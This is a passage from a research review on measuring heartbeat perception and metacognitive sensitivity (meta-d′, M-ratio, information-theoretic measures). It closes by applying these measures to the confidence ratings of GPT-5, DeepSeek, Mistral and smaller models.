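Adams and colleagues used data from the phone version to estimate how many people the two-alternative task might misjudge. Of the 381 people in the pooled data, 55 (14%) chose consistently. Twelve of these followed a fixed fraction of the cycle, and the other 43 preferred a fixed delay. The researchers compared those 43 people's delays with the ones used in two-alternative tasks that detect the pulse at the finger, where synchronous tones play as the pulse arrives there and asynchronous tones play 300 milliseconds later. It isn't clear how far apart a tone and a heartbeat must be before people notice the gap, so the researchers tried three margins.

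| Margin allowed | Matched the synchronous tones | Matched the asynchronous tones | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms either way | 0 (0%) | 1 (2.3%) | 42 (97.7%) |
| 100 ms either way | 9 (20.9%) | 5 (11.6%) | 29 (67.4%) |
| 150 ms either way | 14 (32.6%) | 6 (14.0%) | 23 (53.5%) |

Adams and colleagues did not have scores on the two-alternative task for these 43 people. Some of them might have passed it by choosing whichever series came closer to their heartbeats. Many of the 55 may also have been lucky guessers, because about 19 of 381 people choosing at random would pass on one scoring method alone. But luck doesn't explain why 53.5% matched neither tone at the widest margin. If the delays had been spread evenly over a heartbeat lasting 850 milliseconds, only about 30% would have matched neither. The standard delays seem to suit few people, at least when researchers measure from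 the finger. Versions that use an ECG could do better or worse, and their delays also vary. Researchers have called anything from 0 to 300 milliseconds synchronous and anything from 380 to 600 asynchronous, so the same person could pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

### Measuring beliefs on purpose

Some researchers now measure beliefs about heart rate instead of trying to exclude them. In the Heart Rate Discrimination Task, a participant attends to their heart for about five seconds, hears a series of tones and says whether the tones were faster or slower than their heartbeat. A program uses the earlier answers to set the speed of each new series and find the speed that the participant can't tell apart from their own heart rate. The gap between this speed and the recorded heart rate is the participant's bias. Legrand and colleagues, who designed the task, present it as a measure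 of beliefs. They warn, in a passage quoted in a review by Desmedt and colleagues, against reading the scores as a straightforward measure of sensing the heart, because people may rely on beliefs or on touch.

The Heart Rate Matching Task is quicker and works online. Participants press keys to speed up or slow down a pulsing cartoon heart until it seems to match their own. Half of the trials start slow and half start fast. Moffatt and colleagues, who introduced the task in 2026, conclude from three experiments that it probably measures beliefs too. In the first, with 41 people, bias on the matching task was not significantly related to the six-delay detection task or to counting under strict instructions. In the second, it correlated with counting under ordinary instructions, but only at 0.26. In the third, with 34 people, it correlated with bias on the Heart Rate Discrimination Task at 0.33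 in one session and 0.34 in the other, but neither correlation was significant.

This pattern fits their conclusion, but the evidence is weak. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation with heartbeat perception only if the correlation was at least 0.38, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

The answers also depend on the cartoon's starting speed. In the second experiment, participants set it about 14 beats a minute lower on trials that started slow than on trials that started fast. The midpoint between the slow and fast starts was 70 beats a minute in the first two experiments and 80 in the third, and the average answers were 69, 65 and 83. This comparison is weak evidence because Moffatt and colleagues also changed other details between experiments. Still, people with only a vague idea of their heart rate may partly be reporting the starting speed.

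### How far the tests agree

If counting and detection both measured how well people feel their hearts, the same people should do well on both. Murphy reports a meta-analysis in which the correlation between them was only 0.21, so scores on one account for about 4% of the variation in the other. Defenders of counting reply that detection is harder, because participants must feel a heartbeat and also compare its timing with a tone. If so, people who fail at counting should also fail at detection, but Murphy points out that some people score below 0.5 on counting and still pass a detection task. This is less surprising if they feel their hearts but report only the beats they are sure of. Strict counting instructions may also strengthen the correlation between the two tasks, since Moffatt and colleagues found a significant correlation between strict counting and the six-delay task.

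Murphy estimates that about 70% of people fail the strictest heartbeat tests, and 83% to 90% failed in the recent samples above. Most people may not feel their hearts at rest, but some probably fail because they are distracted or bad at judging timing. Adams and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which 14% of participants failed even when a second tone replaced the heartbeat. Without a control task like this, researchers can't tell people who are distracted or bad at judging timing from those who don't feel their heartbeats.

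In their review, Desmedt and colleagues found eleven new heartbeat tests in thirteen papers published since 2015. Six of the tests are probably open to guessing because they ask about heart rate in some way. In a seventh, participants say whether they felt a heartbeat during intervals of 750 milliseconds. If a person's heart beats 80 or more times a minute, every interval contains at least one beat, so false alarms are impossible and saying "yes" more often always raises the score.

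The review describes three of the tests as promising. One is the Phase Adjustment Task. In another, people tap along with their heartbeats, but no more than 15.6% of participants tap consistently, perhaps because tapping makes the heartbeat harder to feel. The third is a counting task that Larsson and colleagues score by whether a person's counts rise and fall with their actual heart rate, so knowing a typical heart rate doesn't help. The average correlation was −0.22, so people tended to report slightly fewer beats when their hearts beat faster. This test is harder to fake than the original counting task but was far less reliable. Scores from its two halves correlated at 0.22, compared with 0.99 for the original.

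Murphy and Bird (2024), in *Auditing measures of interoceptive accuracy*, agree that the Phase Adjustment Task, which Bird helped develop, is promising, but they reject several criticisms from Desmedt and colleagues' review. Desmedt and colleagues suggest that attending to tones might stop people from noticing their heartbeats. Murphy and Bird reply that there is no evidence for this, and that testing it would require a valid task that measures perception alone. Desmedt and colleagues also object that the task sorts people into only three groups: those who feel their heartbeats, those who don't, and those it can't classify. Murphy and Bird say that this was deliberate, because differences between two people who both score below chance are probably noise.

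Their disagreement about reliability is harder to settle. Scores on the Phase Adjustment Task taken a week apart correlated at 0.51, which Desmedt and colleagues want to improve. Murphy and Bird reply that heartbeat perception may really change from week to week. Murphy criticizes the counting task on the same grounds, because she finds its scores suspiciously stable. These two arguments are consistent, but together they make it hard to treat any retest result as evidence against the Phase Adjustment Task. Comparing the two halves of a single session would be more informative, since a person's state has less time to change, but nobody had done this when Desmedt and colleagues wrote their review.

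### Touch, signal strength and habit

Even a test that nobody could pass by guessing wouldn't show how a person senses the beat. The heart knocks against the chest wall, and the pulse moves the skin at the neck and fingertips, so people may feel it by touch. Nackley and Friedman note that heartbeat tasks activate the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, as well as areas that process the body's internal state. Desmedt and colleagues cite a study in which people scored higher at counting heartbeats with a clip on their finger than with ECG electrodes, perhaps because the clip pressed on the skin. The Phase Adjustment Task can't rule out touch, because a person who always feels the beat in the skin of their chest will choose just as consistently as one who feels it through nerves from the heart.

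Whether this counts as interoception depends on the definition. Hodgetts and colleagues treated vibrations on the skin as an external stimulus because they reach the brain through nerves for touch. Murphy and Bird suggest defining interoception by whether people can perceive an internal signal unaided, since researchers disagree about which nerve pathways qualify. Their definition would exclude feeling the pulse against a clip but include feeling it against the chest wall.

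People's hearts also differ in how strong a signal they produce. Desmedt and colleagues compare heartbeat tests to an eye test in which some patients get larger letters. A heart that contracts more forcefully is easier to feel, and body fat may make it harder. Signal detection theory doesn't solve this, because a stronger signal and greater sensitivity both raise d′. Murphy thinks the worry is somewhat overstated, since a person with a weak signal will still miss information about their body in daily life. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people notice, but less so if it is to find out how well they perceive. Murphy also accepts that the reason a person misses the signal would matter for treatment.

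Researchers come closer to controlling the signal when they test the stomach. In one task from the review, 40 people swallowed a vibrating capsule that the experimenter could switch on and off, and tapped whenever they felt it. Like concept injection, the task has a known signal and periods without one. But nobody knows whether people who notice the capsule are also good at noticing natural sensations, and injection has a similar weakness. The same vibration may also be weaker in a larger stomach.

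In all of these tests, participants are told to pay attention to their bodies, so the results don't show whether people use bodily signals when nobody asks, which Murphy calls propensity. For example, one person might decide to eat because they feel hungry and another because it is noon, even if both could detect hunger when told to look for it. Murphy and Bird describe a task that compares internal and external sources of information. A participant breathes out into a device, tries to breathe out a set percentage of that amount, and estimates how close they came. They do this both with and without being able to hear their breath. If their estimates are the same either way, they were probably relying on internal signals even when they could hear their breath. Desmedt and colleagues had classified this as an accuracy test, though they acknowledged that this was debatable, and Murphy and Bird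 object that it was never meant to be one. Lindsey's question about injected thoughts also specifies what the model should look for, so a correct answer is weak evidence of whether the model would use such information unprompted.

### Accuracy, self-reported ability and insight

In 2015, Garfinkel and colleagues proposed separating three things that researchers had often called by the same name. Accuracy is how well a person does on a test. Self-reported ability, which they call sensibility, is how good the person believes they are at it. Insight, which they call awareness, is how well the two match, for example whether a person is more confident when they are right.

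People's accuracy often doesn't match their self-reports. In the online experiment by Moffatt and colleagues, errors in matching the heart rate had no significant relation to total scores on three questionnaires about sensing the body. Confidence in the task did correlate with two of them, at about 0.3. But people who were confident about matching their heart rate also tended to be confident about matching the speed of a series of tones, with a correlation of 0.54, and confidence in the tone task was related to the questionnaires to a similar degree. The questionnaires may therefore partly reflect general self-confidence. Desmedt, Heeren and colleagues (2022) compared the most cited questionnaires in 1,003 people and found that they don't agree well with each other either. The difference between accuracy and self-report can matter for patients. *Interoception in migraine is characterised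 by normal accuracy but altered sensibility* (2025) describes people whose test performance was normal but whose self-reports were not.

Insight is harder to measure because it requires both a valid accuracy score and confidence ratings that change from trial to trial. In the experiment by Hodgetts and colleagues, more than 80% of the variation in confidence came from stable differences between people. Some were nearly always confident and others nearly always doubtful, so each person's ratings had little variation to compare with their success on individual trials.

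The delay problem also distorts the measurement of insight. Adams and colleagues describe a person who feels their heartbeats clearly but finds that neither series of tones fits. The person chooses the closer series each time and rightly says they are not confident that it matched. If that series is the one labelled synchronous, the researcher will record perfect accuracy with low confidence and wrongly conclude that the person lacks insight.

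## How does meta-d′ separate self-monitoring from skill and bias?

One way to measure insight is to check whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. But the size of that difference also depends on how good they are at the task and how freely they use the top of the confidence scale.

A type 1 judgement is about the stimulus, for example that the tones were in time with the heart. A type 2 judgement is about whether the type 1 judgement was right, and people usually give it as a confidence rating. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well these ratings separate someone's right answers from their wrong ones, and metacognitive bias is how high the ratings are overall. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. This person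 is badly overconfident, but anyone who knew the pattern could use the ratings to identify every mistake.

### Why a link between confidence and accuracy misleads

Suppose an observer is shown stimulus A or stimulus B on each trial. The evidence is a number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −d′/2 for A and d′/2 for B. The observer answers "B" if the number is above 0 and "A" if it is below, and reports high confidence if it is above 1 or below −1. The same number determines both the answer and the confidence, so no evidence is lost between them and the self-monitoring is ideal.

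If d′ is 1, the evidence is above 0 on 69.15% of B trials and above 1 on 30.85%. High confidence therefore follows 30.85/69.15, or 44.6%, of right answers. The same calculation for wrong answers gives 21.7%.

| d′ | Right answers | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | Correlation of confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 44.6% | 21.7% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 59.4% | 14.3% | 0.33 |

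The observer with a d′ of 2 seems to know itself much better, although self-monitoring is equally good in both rows. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, attributes the difference to guessing. Someone with weaker evidence has to guess more often, and even an ideal observer can't tell which guesses are right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, illustrate the extreme case with a person who performs at chance. All of that person's right answers are lucky guesses, so there is nothing for them to have insight into.

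Bias causes a separate problem. If the observer with a d′ of 1 becomes more cautious and reports high confidence only when the evidence is above 2 or below −2, the correlation falls from 0.22 to 0.14, even though the evidence is the same.

A d′ calculated for confidence still depends on bias. It is the z-value of the type 2 hit rate (the share of right answers given with high confidence) minus the z-value of the type 2 false-alarm rate (the share of wrong answers given with high confidence). For the observer in the first row, it is 0.65 with the original threshold and 0.75 with the cautious one. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, but the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers are pieces of bell curves, cut off at the criterion.

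Another option is the type 2 AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In theory it removes the effect of bias, but it still depends on skill. The two observers in the table score 0.61 and 0.73. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* therefore dropped its original plan to compare people's AUROCs on four tasks, since performance varied between them.

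### How to calculate meta-d′

Maniscalco and Lau published a different solution in 2012. They asked how good an ideal observer would have to be at the task to produce the confidence ratings a person gave, and called the answer meta-d′.

The method needs a two-choice task with a confidence rating for every answer. The researcher starts by counting how often each rating occurs for each combination of stimulus and answer. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, gives an example with three levels of confidence, where 3 is the highest:

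| Stimulus | "A", 3 | "A", 2 | "A", 1 | "B", 1 | "B", 2 | "B", 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 89 |

The answers alone give the ordinary d′. This person said "B" on 128 of 146 B trials and on 16 of 186 A trials, so their d′ is about 2.52.

The researcher then calculates the type 2 rates separately for "A" and "B" answers. Of the 128 correct "B" answers, 89 (69.5%) have the highest confidence rating, compared with 1 of the 16 incorrect ones (6.3%). If ratings of 2 also count as confident, the rates are 90.6% and 37.5%. The "A" answers give two more pairs of rates.

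The next step is to find the ideal observer who would produce these rates. Let m be meta-d′, c the criterion for answering "B", and t the threshold for a confident "B". Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x. For "B" answers the model predicts

type 2 hit rate = [1 − Φ(t − m/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − m/2)]

type 2 false-alarm rate = [1 − Φ(t + m/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + m/2)]

With m = 1, c = 0 and t = 1, these formulas give the 44.6% and 21.7% in the first table. With several confidence levels there are several thresholds, and the probability of each rating is the difference between neighbouring rates. A computer searches for the values that maximise the likelihood

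L = product of P(rating | stimulus, answer)^count

over every cell of the table. With k confidence levels it fits 2(k − 1) thresholds as well as meta-d′, which makes five numbers in Fleming's example. The thresholds have to stay in order, and the criterion, relative to d′, stays at the value calculated from the person's answers. The probabilities are conditional on the stimulus and the answer, so a person doesn't get a higher meta-d′ just for being right more often.

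Since meta-d′ is in the same units as d′, one can be divided by the other:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Suppose someone gets 84.1% of answers right, which is a d′ of 2, but reports high confidence after 44.6% of right answers and 21.7% of wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would have these type 2 rates, so the person's meta-d′ is 1 and their M-ratio is 0.5. Both ideal observers in the first table have an M-ratio of 1.

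### What values below and above 1 mean

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative about accuracy as the evidence behind the answers allows, and 0 means that it carries no information about accuracy. Fleming and Lau interpret 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence is lost between the answer and the confidence rating. When Fleming simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 and added noise to the confidence but not to the answers, the M-ratio fell to about 0.64.

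The ratio meta-d′/d′ can exceed 1 when people learn something after they answer. For example, someone who immediately notices that they pressed the wrong key will give that answer a very low confidence rating, although they could not have predicted the error from the evidence behind the key press.

These are only the simplest explanations. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, advises researchers not to assume that a value below 1 shows a loss of information or that a value above 1 shows a gain. A low value can also come from confidence thresholds that drift during the experiment, which meta-d′ can't distinguish from noisier evidence. Another possibility is that people judge confidence only by the evidence for the answer they chose and ignore the evidence against it. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain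 seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* discusses an experiment based on this idea. As the idea predicts, metacognitive sensitivity fell under certain conditions while performance on the task improved.

High M-ratios often come from mixing easy and hard trials. Suppose a person answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right. Their overall accuracy is 75%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35. If they report high confidence on every easy question and on none of the hard ones, high confidence follows 63% of their right answers and 10% of their wrong ones. An ideal observer would need a d′ of about 2.45 to produce these ratings, so meta-d′ is 2.45 and the M-ratio is about 1.8. But anyone who could tell which questions were easy could have given the same ratings without knowing anything about the person's thoughts.

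Rahnev therefore recommends a single level of difficulty where possible. This is hard to combine with the common practice of adjusting difficulty during the experiment to keep everyone at the same accuracy. Guggenmos points out that adjustments may be larger in some groups, for example in patients whose concentration fluctuates. These patients could then appear to have better insight only because their trials varied more in difficulty.

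### When to use the hierarchical version

In Fleming's example, 34 of the 332 answers were wrong, and only four of those had the highest confidence rating, so a few lapses of attention could change the estimate noticeably. With fewer trials, some cells of the table are empty. Researchers usually then add a small number to every cell, which can bias the result.

Fleming's hierarchical version estimates everyone's M-ratio together. It assumes that the logarithms of the M-ratios follow a bell curve across the group, and estimates the curve's centre and width along with each person's M-ratio. People with little data get estimates closer to the group's average. The method gives a range of plausible values for the group and doesn't require a correction for empty cells.

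Fleming compared the methods by simulating groups of 20 people with a known M-ratio and between 20 and 400 trials each. With fewer than about 200 trials per person, the ordinary methods too often found a significant difference from the true value. The hierarchical method kept these false positives under control with as few as about 50 trials. With about 20 trials and a high d′, all the methods overestimated the M-ratio.

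Researchers need the hierarchical version when they are asking about a group and have few trials per person, as is common with patients. Fleming applied it to seven people with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex and 19 healthy people, who judged which of two patches contained more dots. The patients had a lower M-ratio, although with only seven patients the range of plausible values was wide. For one person with many trials, the ordinary fit is simpler. Researchers shouldn't run a t-test on individual estimates from the hierarchical model, because each estimate is already influenced by everyone else's data.

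### How well the M-ratio works in practice

Rahnev compared 17 measures of metacognition using six large datasets from perception experiments. In one test, Rahnev made some confidence ratings less informative by lowering them one point on right answers and raising them one point on wrong ones. In a dataset with 3,000 trials per person, altering 2% of trials this way lowered the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% lowered it to 0.72. All 17 measures fell, so they all respond to how informative confidence is.

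The measures differ more in what else affects them. The table gives Rahnev's average effects in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. An ideal measure would have zeros in both columns.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| meta-d′ − d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |
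| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ to get the M-ratio removes most of the effect of skill but slightly overcorrects. Guggenmos found this too in data from nearly 7,000 people, where the M-ratio fell by 0.08 for each additional unit of d′. The hierarchical version handles scarce data better, but it fell by 0.19, so it is no better at removing the effect of skill. Confidence also affects the M-ratio, which is more troubling because signal detection theory was supposed to remove that effect.

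The M-ratio also becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, because d′ is its denominator. Even among people with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, Guggenmos found that 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. Rahnev recommends a d′ above 1, or about 69% correct answers, and Guggenmos recommends about 80%. Most people fall well short of these levels on the usual heartbeat detection task, so their M-ratios would mostly reflect noise.

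Guggenmos suggests a minimum of 400 trials. With fewer, two estimates for the same person correlated at 0.6 or less, compared with about 0.7 for 400 to 600 trials and 0.85 for 600 to 800. Guggenmos calls this test-retest reliability, but Rahnev points out that the two estimates came from two halves of the same data. In datasets with a single condition, Rahnev found correlations above 0.83 between estimates from odd and even trials with only 100 trials, and suspects that Guggenmos got lower figures because many of the studies in the database mixed conditions.

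Reliability from one day to another is much worse. Rahnev could test this in only one dataset, in which 70 people did the same task on six days.

| Trials per estimate | Reliability of the M-ratio across days |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.42 |

Rahnev found that the reliability of average confidence stayed above 0.86 regardless of the number of trials. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* reports a reliability of 0.86 for 120 people who played a 40-trial game 15 times over eight weeks. People's general level of confidence is therefore a stable trait, but how well their confidence tracks their accuracy may not be, or researchers may not yet be able to measure it well enough to tell. As with heartbeat counting, the most reliable score does not measure the ability being tested. Rahnev advises using at least 100 trials per person,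 and ideally 400 in studies of differences between people.

The method also assumes that the evidence varies equally for both stimuli. This is often reasonable when people choose between two similar things, such as a tilt to the left or to the right, but less so when they decide whether something is there at all. In the task discussed in *I know that I know*, people were more confident in hits than in false alarms, as expected, but less confident when they correctly said "no" than when they wrongly said "no". Researchers could fit meta-d′ separately for "yes" and "no" answers, but Fleming warns that a difference between the two is hard to distinguish from a difference in how much the evidence varies for each stimulus. This matters whenever a test involves reporting whether a signal is present, including when researchers ask a language model whether it notices an injected thought.

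Meta-d′ requires two stimuli and two possible answers. Counting heartbeats, turning a dial or answering a general knowledge question doesn't fit this format. Researchers can force open-ended questions into it by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli, but *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the M-ratio will be close to 1 whatever the confidence ratings are.

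Despite all this, Rahnev found no measure clearly better than the M-ratio and still recommends it as the default, alongside at least one other measure.

### Measuring confidence by the information it carries

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes a measure that needs neither bell curves nor a two-choice task. It asks how much less uncertain one is about whether an answer is right after learning how confident the person was:

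meta-I = H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit if right and wrong answers are equally likely and 0 if the outcome is certain. For an answer with probability p of being right,

H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

In Dayan's example, a person gave 855 right answers in 998 trials, which leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether any given answer was right. They gave 420 answers with high confidence, and 415 of these were right, which leaves 0.093 bits. Of the 578 answers with low confidence, 440 were right, which leaves 0.793 bits. Weighted by how often each rating occurred, the remaining uncertainty is 0.499 bits. The person's confidence therefore carried 0.094 bits of information about whether they were right.

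Dayan turns this number into a measure of efficiency in one of two ways. Dividing it by the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide gives a measure close to the M-ratio. Dividing it by H(correct) gives the share of the uncertainty that confidence removes, which is 16% in the example. The first version requires a d′, as the M-ratio does, so only the second works for open-ended questions. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* applies measures of this kind to face matching.

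The two versions can give very different impressions of the same observer. Dayan simulated an observer with a d′ of 1 whose confidence also drew on separate, noisy information. The M-ratio was 1.7 and the first version of the new measure was 2, so the confidence was far better than the answers would suggest. But the confidence removed only 12% of the uncertainty about whether the answers were right.

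The second version doesn't fully separate self-monitoring from skill. Both ideal observers in the first table monitor themselves perfectly, but confidence removes 4% of the uncertainty for the one with a d′ of 1 and 13% for the one with a d′ of 2. Comparisons between people or systems with different accuracy can therefore still be misleading.

The measure can also rise when people have more confidence levels to choose from. That is reasonable if they use the extra levels well, but it makes studies harder to compare. In small samples the measure tends to be too high, because even random ratings will be slightly related to accuracy by chance. Researchers can estimate this error by shuffling the ratings and repeating the calculation. The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship, so someone who is reliably more confident when they are wrong can get a high score.

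### What these methods show about heartbeats and breathing

The Heart Rate Discrimination Task suits this analysis better than heartbeat detection does, because it has two possible answers and its difficulty is adjustable. Legrand and colleagues gave it to 223 healthy people, who also did a control version with sounds in place of their heartbeats. Participants' judgements were more biased and less precise for their hearts than for the sounds, and their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

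This probably reflects a real difference, but its size is uncertain. If difficulty varied more in one version than the other, that could have affected the comparison. It is also unclear what participants had poor insight into. If they relied on beliefs about their heart rate, the result may only show that they didn't know how wrong those beliefs were.

In 2016, Garfinkel and colleagues compared how well people perceive their heartbeats and their breathing. People who perceived their heartbeats accurately were not especially accurate at perceiving their breathing. But people whose confidence matched their accuracy on one task tended to show the same match on the other. Shared skill probably doesn't explain this, since accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. People may have a general ability to judge how good their bodily evidence is, or some people may use confidence scales more carefully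 than others.

Studies of metacognition for things other than bodily signals don't settle which is right. Fleming notes that some have found a modest correlation between metacognition for perception and for memory, while others have found none. An earlier study of the patients with prefrontal damage found impaired metacognition on a visual task but not on a memory task, which suggests that at least part of the ability is domain-specific.

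Low reliability makes all of these results hard to interpret. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

r(observed) = r(true) · √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Rahnev found that M-ratio has a reliability of 0.23 with 100 trials. At that reliability, M-ratios for heartbeats and breathing would correlate at only about 0.23 even if metacognition for both were the same ability, and a study would need about 146 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. If the true correlation were 0.5, the observed one would be about 0.12 and the study would need nearly 600 people. A small study that finds no correlation is therefore weak evidence that the abilities are separate. Being good at perceiving one bodily signal doesn't seem to predict being good at perceiving another, but it is still unclear whether metacognition carries over between signals.

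### Informative confidence without self-monitoring

Even a perfectly measured M-ratio would not show how confidence arises. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three models of that process.

In the first-order model, confidence comes from the same evidence as the answer. The ideal observer in the first table is an example. If this observer gave its confidence as a probability, it would calculate

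confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d′ · |x|))

where |x| is the distance of the evidence from 0. With a d′ of 1, evidence of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, and evidence of 0 gives 50%. Confidence can't go below 50%, because if the evidence favoured the other answer, the observer would have given that answer instead. This observer can be unsure but can never believe that it has just made a mistake.

The postdecisional model adds evidence that arrives after the answer. If the new evidence strongly favours the other answer, confidence in the original one falls below 50% and the observer recognises an error.

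In the second-order model, confidence is based on separate evidence that is correlated with the evidence behind the answer. The system uses this evidence and its answer to infer what the decision was probably based on. Fleming and Daw point out that this is the same calculation as judging somebody else's answer. In one of their simulations, the evidence for confidence favoured neither stimulus, but confidence was still about 70% because the system took into account that its answers are usually right.

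Distinguishing these models requires carefully chosen experiments. When a stimulus gets stronger, people typically become more confident in their right answers and less confident in their wrong ones. All three models predict this pattern, so it isn't by itself evidence of self-monitoring. Evidence that people notice their own errors rules out the first-order model in its simplest form, but not the postdecisional model.

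Only the second-order model predicts that giving an answer should itself make confidence more informative, since the answer is a clue to the evidence behind it. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Their confidence separated right from wrong answers better when they rated it after answering than before. In two experiments, *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* also found higher metacognitive efficiency when people had information about their own action. The second-order model also predicts lower confidence after answering, but the drop was not significant in the anagram experiment and appeared in only one of the other two. People who answer first may also have more time to think before they rate their confidence, which would make their ratings more informative under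 the postdecisional model too.

A similar ambiguity came up in research on the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* found that people's ratings of agency depended on how noisy the sensory information was. This pattern would appear if people monitored the noise in their own perception, but a first-order model, in which people don't represent that noise, could also explain it.

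The M-ratio doesn't distinguish first-order from second-order models of confidence. A first-order observer scores exactly 1, the ideal value, without representing anything about its own state, while a second-order observer with noisy evidence for its confidence can score much lower. Fleming and Daw see meta-d′ as complementary to such models because it measures how informative confidence is, not how that confidence was produced.

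## What does meta-d′ show about language models?

Language models can answer far more questions than any volunteer, so researchers who measure their confidence aren't limited to 100 or 400 trials, but they still disagree about the results. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies in which models seem to monitor themselves and several others which conclude that the models' confidence judgements are still far from effective. This disagreement may be partly due to the measures, because almost all of this research, according to Servajean and Servajean, used scores that also rise when a model gets better at the task.

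### Two-choice tasks with thousands of trials

Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks that suit meta-d′. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They answered and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in response to the same prompt, and each sentence was in a new conversation. Each model did 20,000 trials of the first task, where mistakes were rare, and 10,000 of each of the other two.

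| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Positive or negative | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Positive or negative | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
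| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, but less well than the evidence behind the answers would have allowed.

AUROC and M-ratio often lead to different conclusions. DeepSeek's M-ratio is about 0.7 on both the first and last tasks, but its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.57 as its d′ falls from 3.24 to 1.26. That drop in AUROC could be mistaken for a collapse in self-monitoring. Across the nine rows, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. AUROC and M-ratio can also put the same two cases in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences are statistically significant.

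Somebody deciding which answers to check by hand needs the AUROC, because it measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The M-ratio is better for comparing how well models use their evidence. These M-ratios may be too high, because the sentences probably differed in difficulty, which tends to raise the M-ratio. Servajean and Servajean claim only that the models' ratings carry useful information, not that the models monitor themselves.

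In a second experiment, they warned the models that one of the two answers was risky. GPT-5's criterion on the speech-or-writing task was −0.13 without a warning, −1.21 with a warning about one answer and 1.00 with a warning about the other. Mistral's moved much less (0.17, −0.27 and 0.15). A sentence in the prompt can make a model much more or less ready to give an answer without telling it anything about the case. Some warnings also changed d′, by up to 41% for GPT-5 on the missing-word task, although in theory a warning should move only the criterion. Researchers who compare prompts in introspection experiments therefore can't assume that the wording affects only a model's readiness to say "yes".

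### How a faulty scorer produced a finding

Cacioli's study of four smaller models went through three versions, and its main result changed each time. The models were Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and two forms of Llama-3-8B, one trained to follow instructions and one not. Each answered 8,000 general knowledge questions from two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, at seven temperatures, which makes 224,000 answers in all. Instead of asking for ratings, Cacioli measured confidence by the average log-probability of the L tokens in the answer:

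confidence = (1/L) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

The first version reported M-ratios, but the questions were open-ended, so the ratio would stay near 1 whatever a model's confidence was like. The differences between models had another source, and correlated at 0.95 with a ratio comparing the spread of confidence for wrong answers with the spread for right ones.

For open-ended questions, the second version replaced the M-ratio with Dayan's measure, which is the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the model's confidence removes. This reversed the difference between models. On TriviaQA, Mistral answered 43% of questions correctly and its confidence removed 33% of the uncertainty, while Gemma answered 60% correctly and its confidence removed 14%. Across the four models, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was (rank correlation −1.00).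 Cacioli reported the same pattern on Natural Questions.

Cacioli was rightly cautious about this, since four models will fall into a perfectly inverse order by chance one time in 24. The order could also arise because a weak model makes many obvious mistakes with low confidence, while the mistakes a strong model still makes tend to be near misses, which are harder to detect from its confidence.

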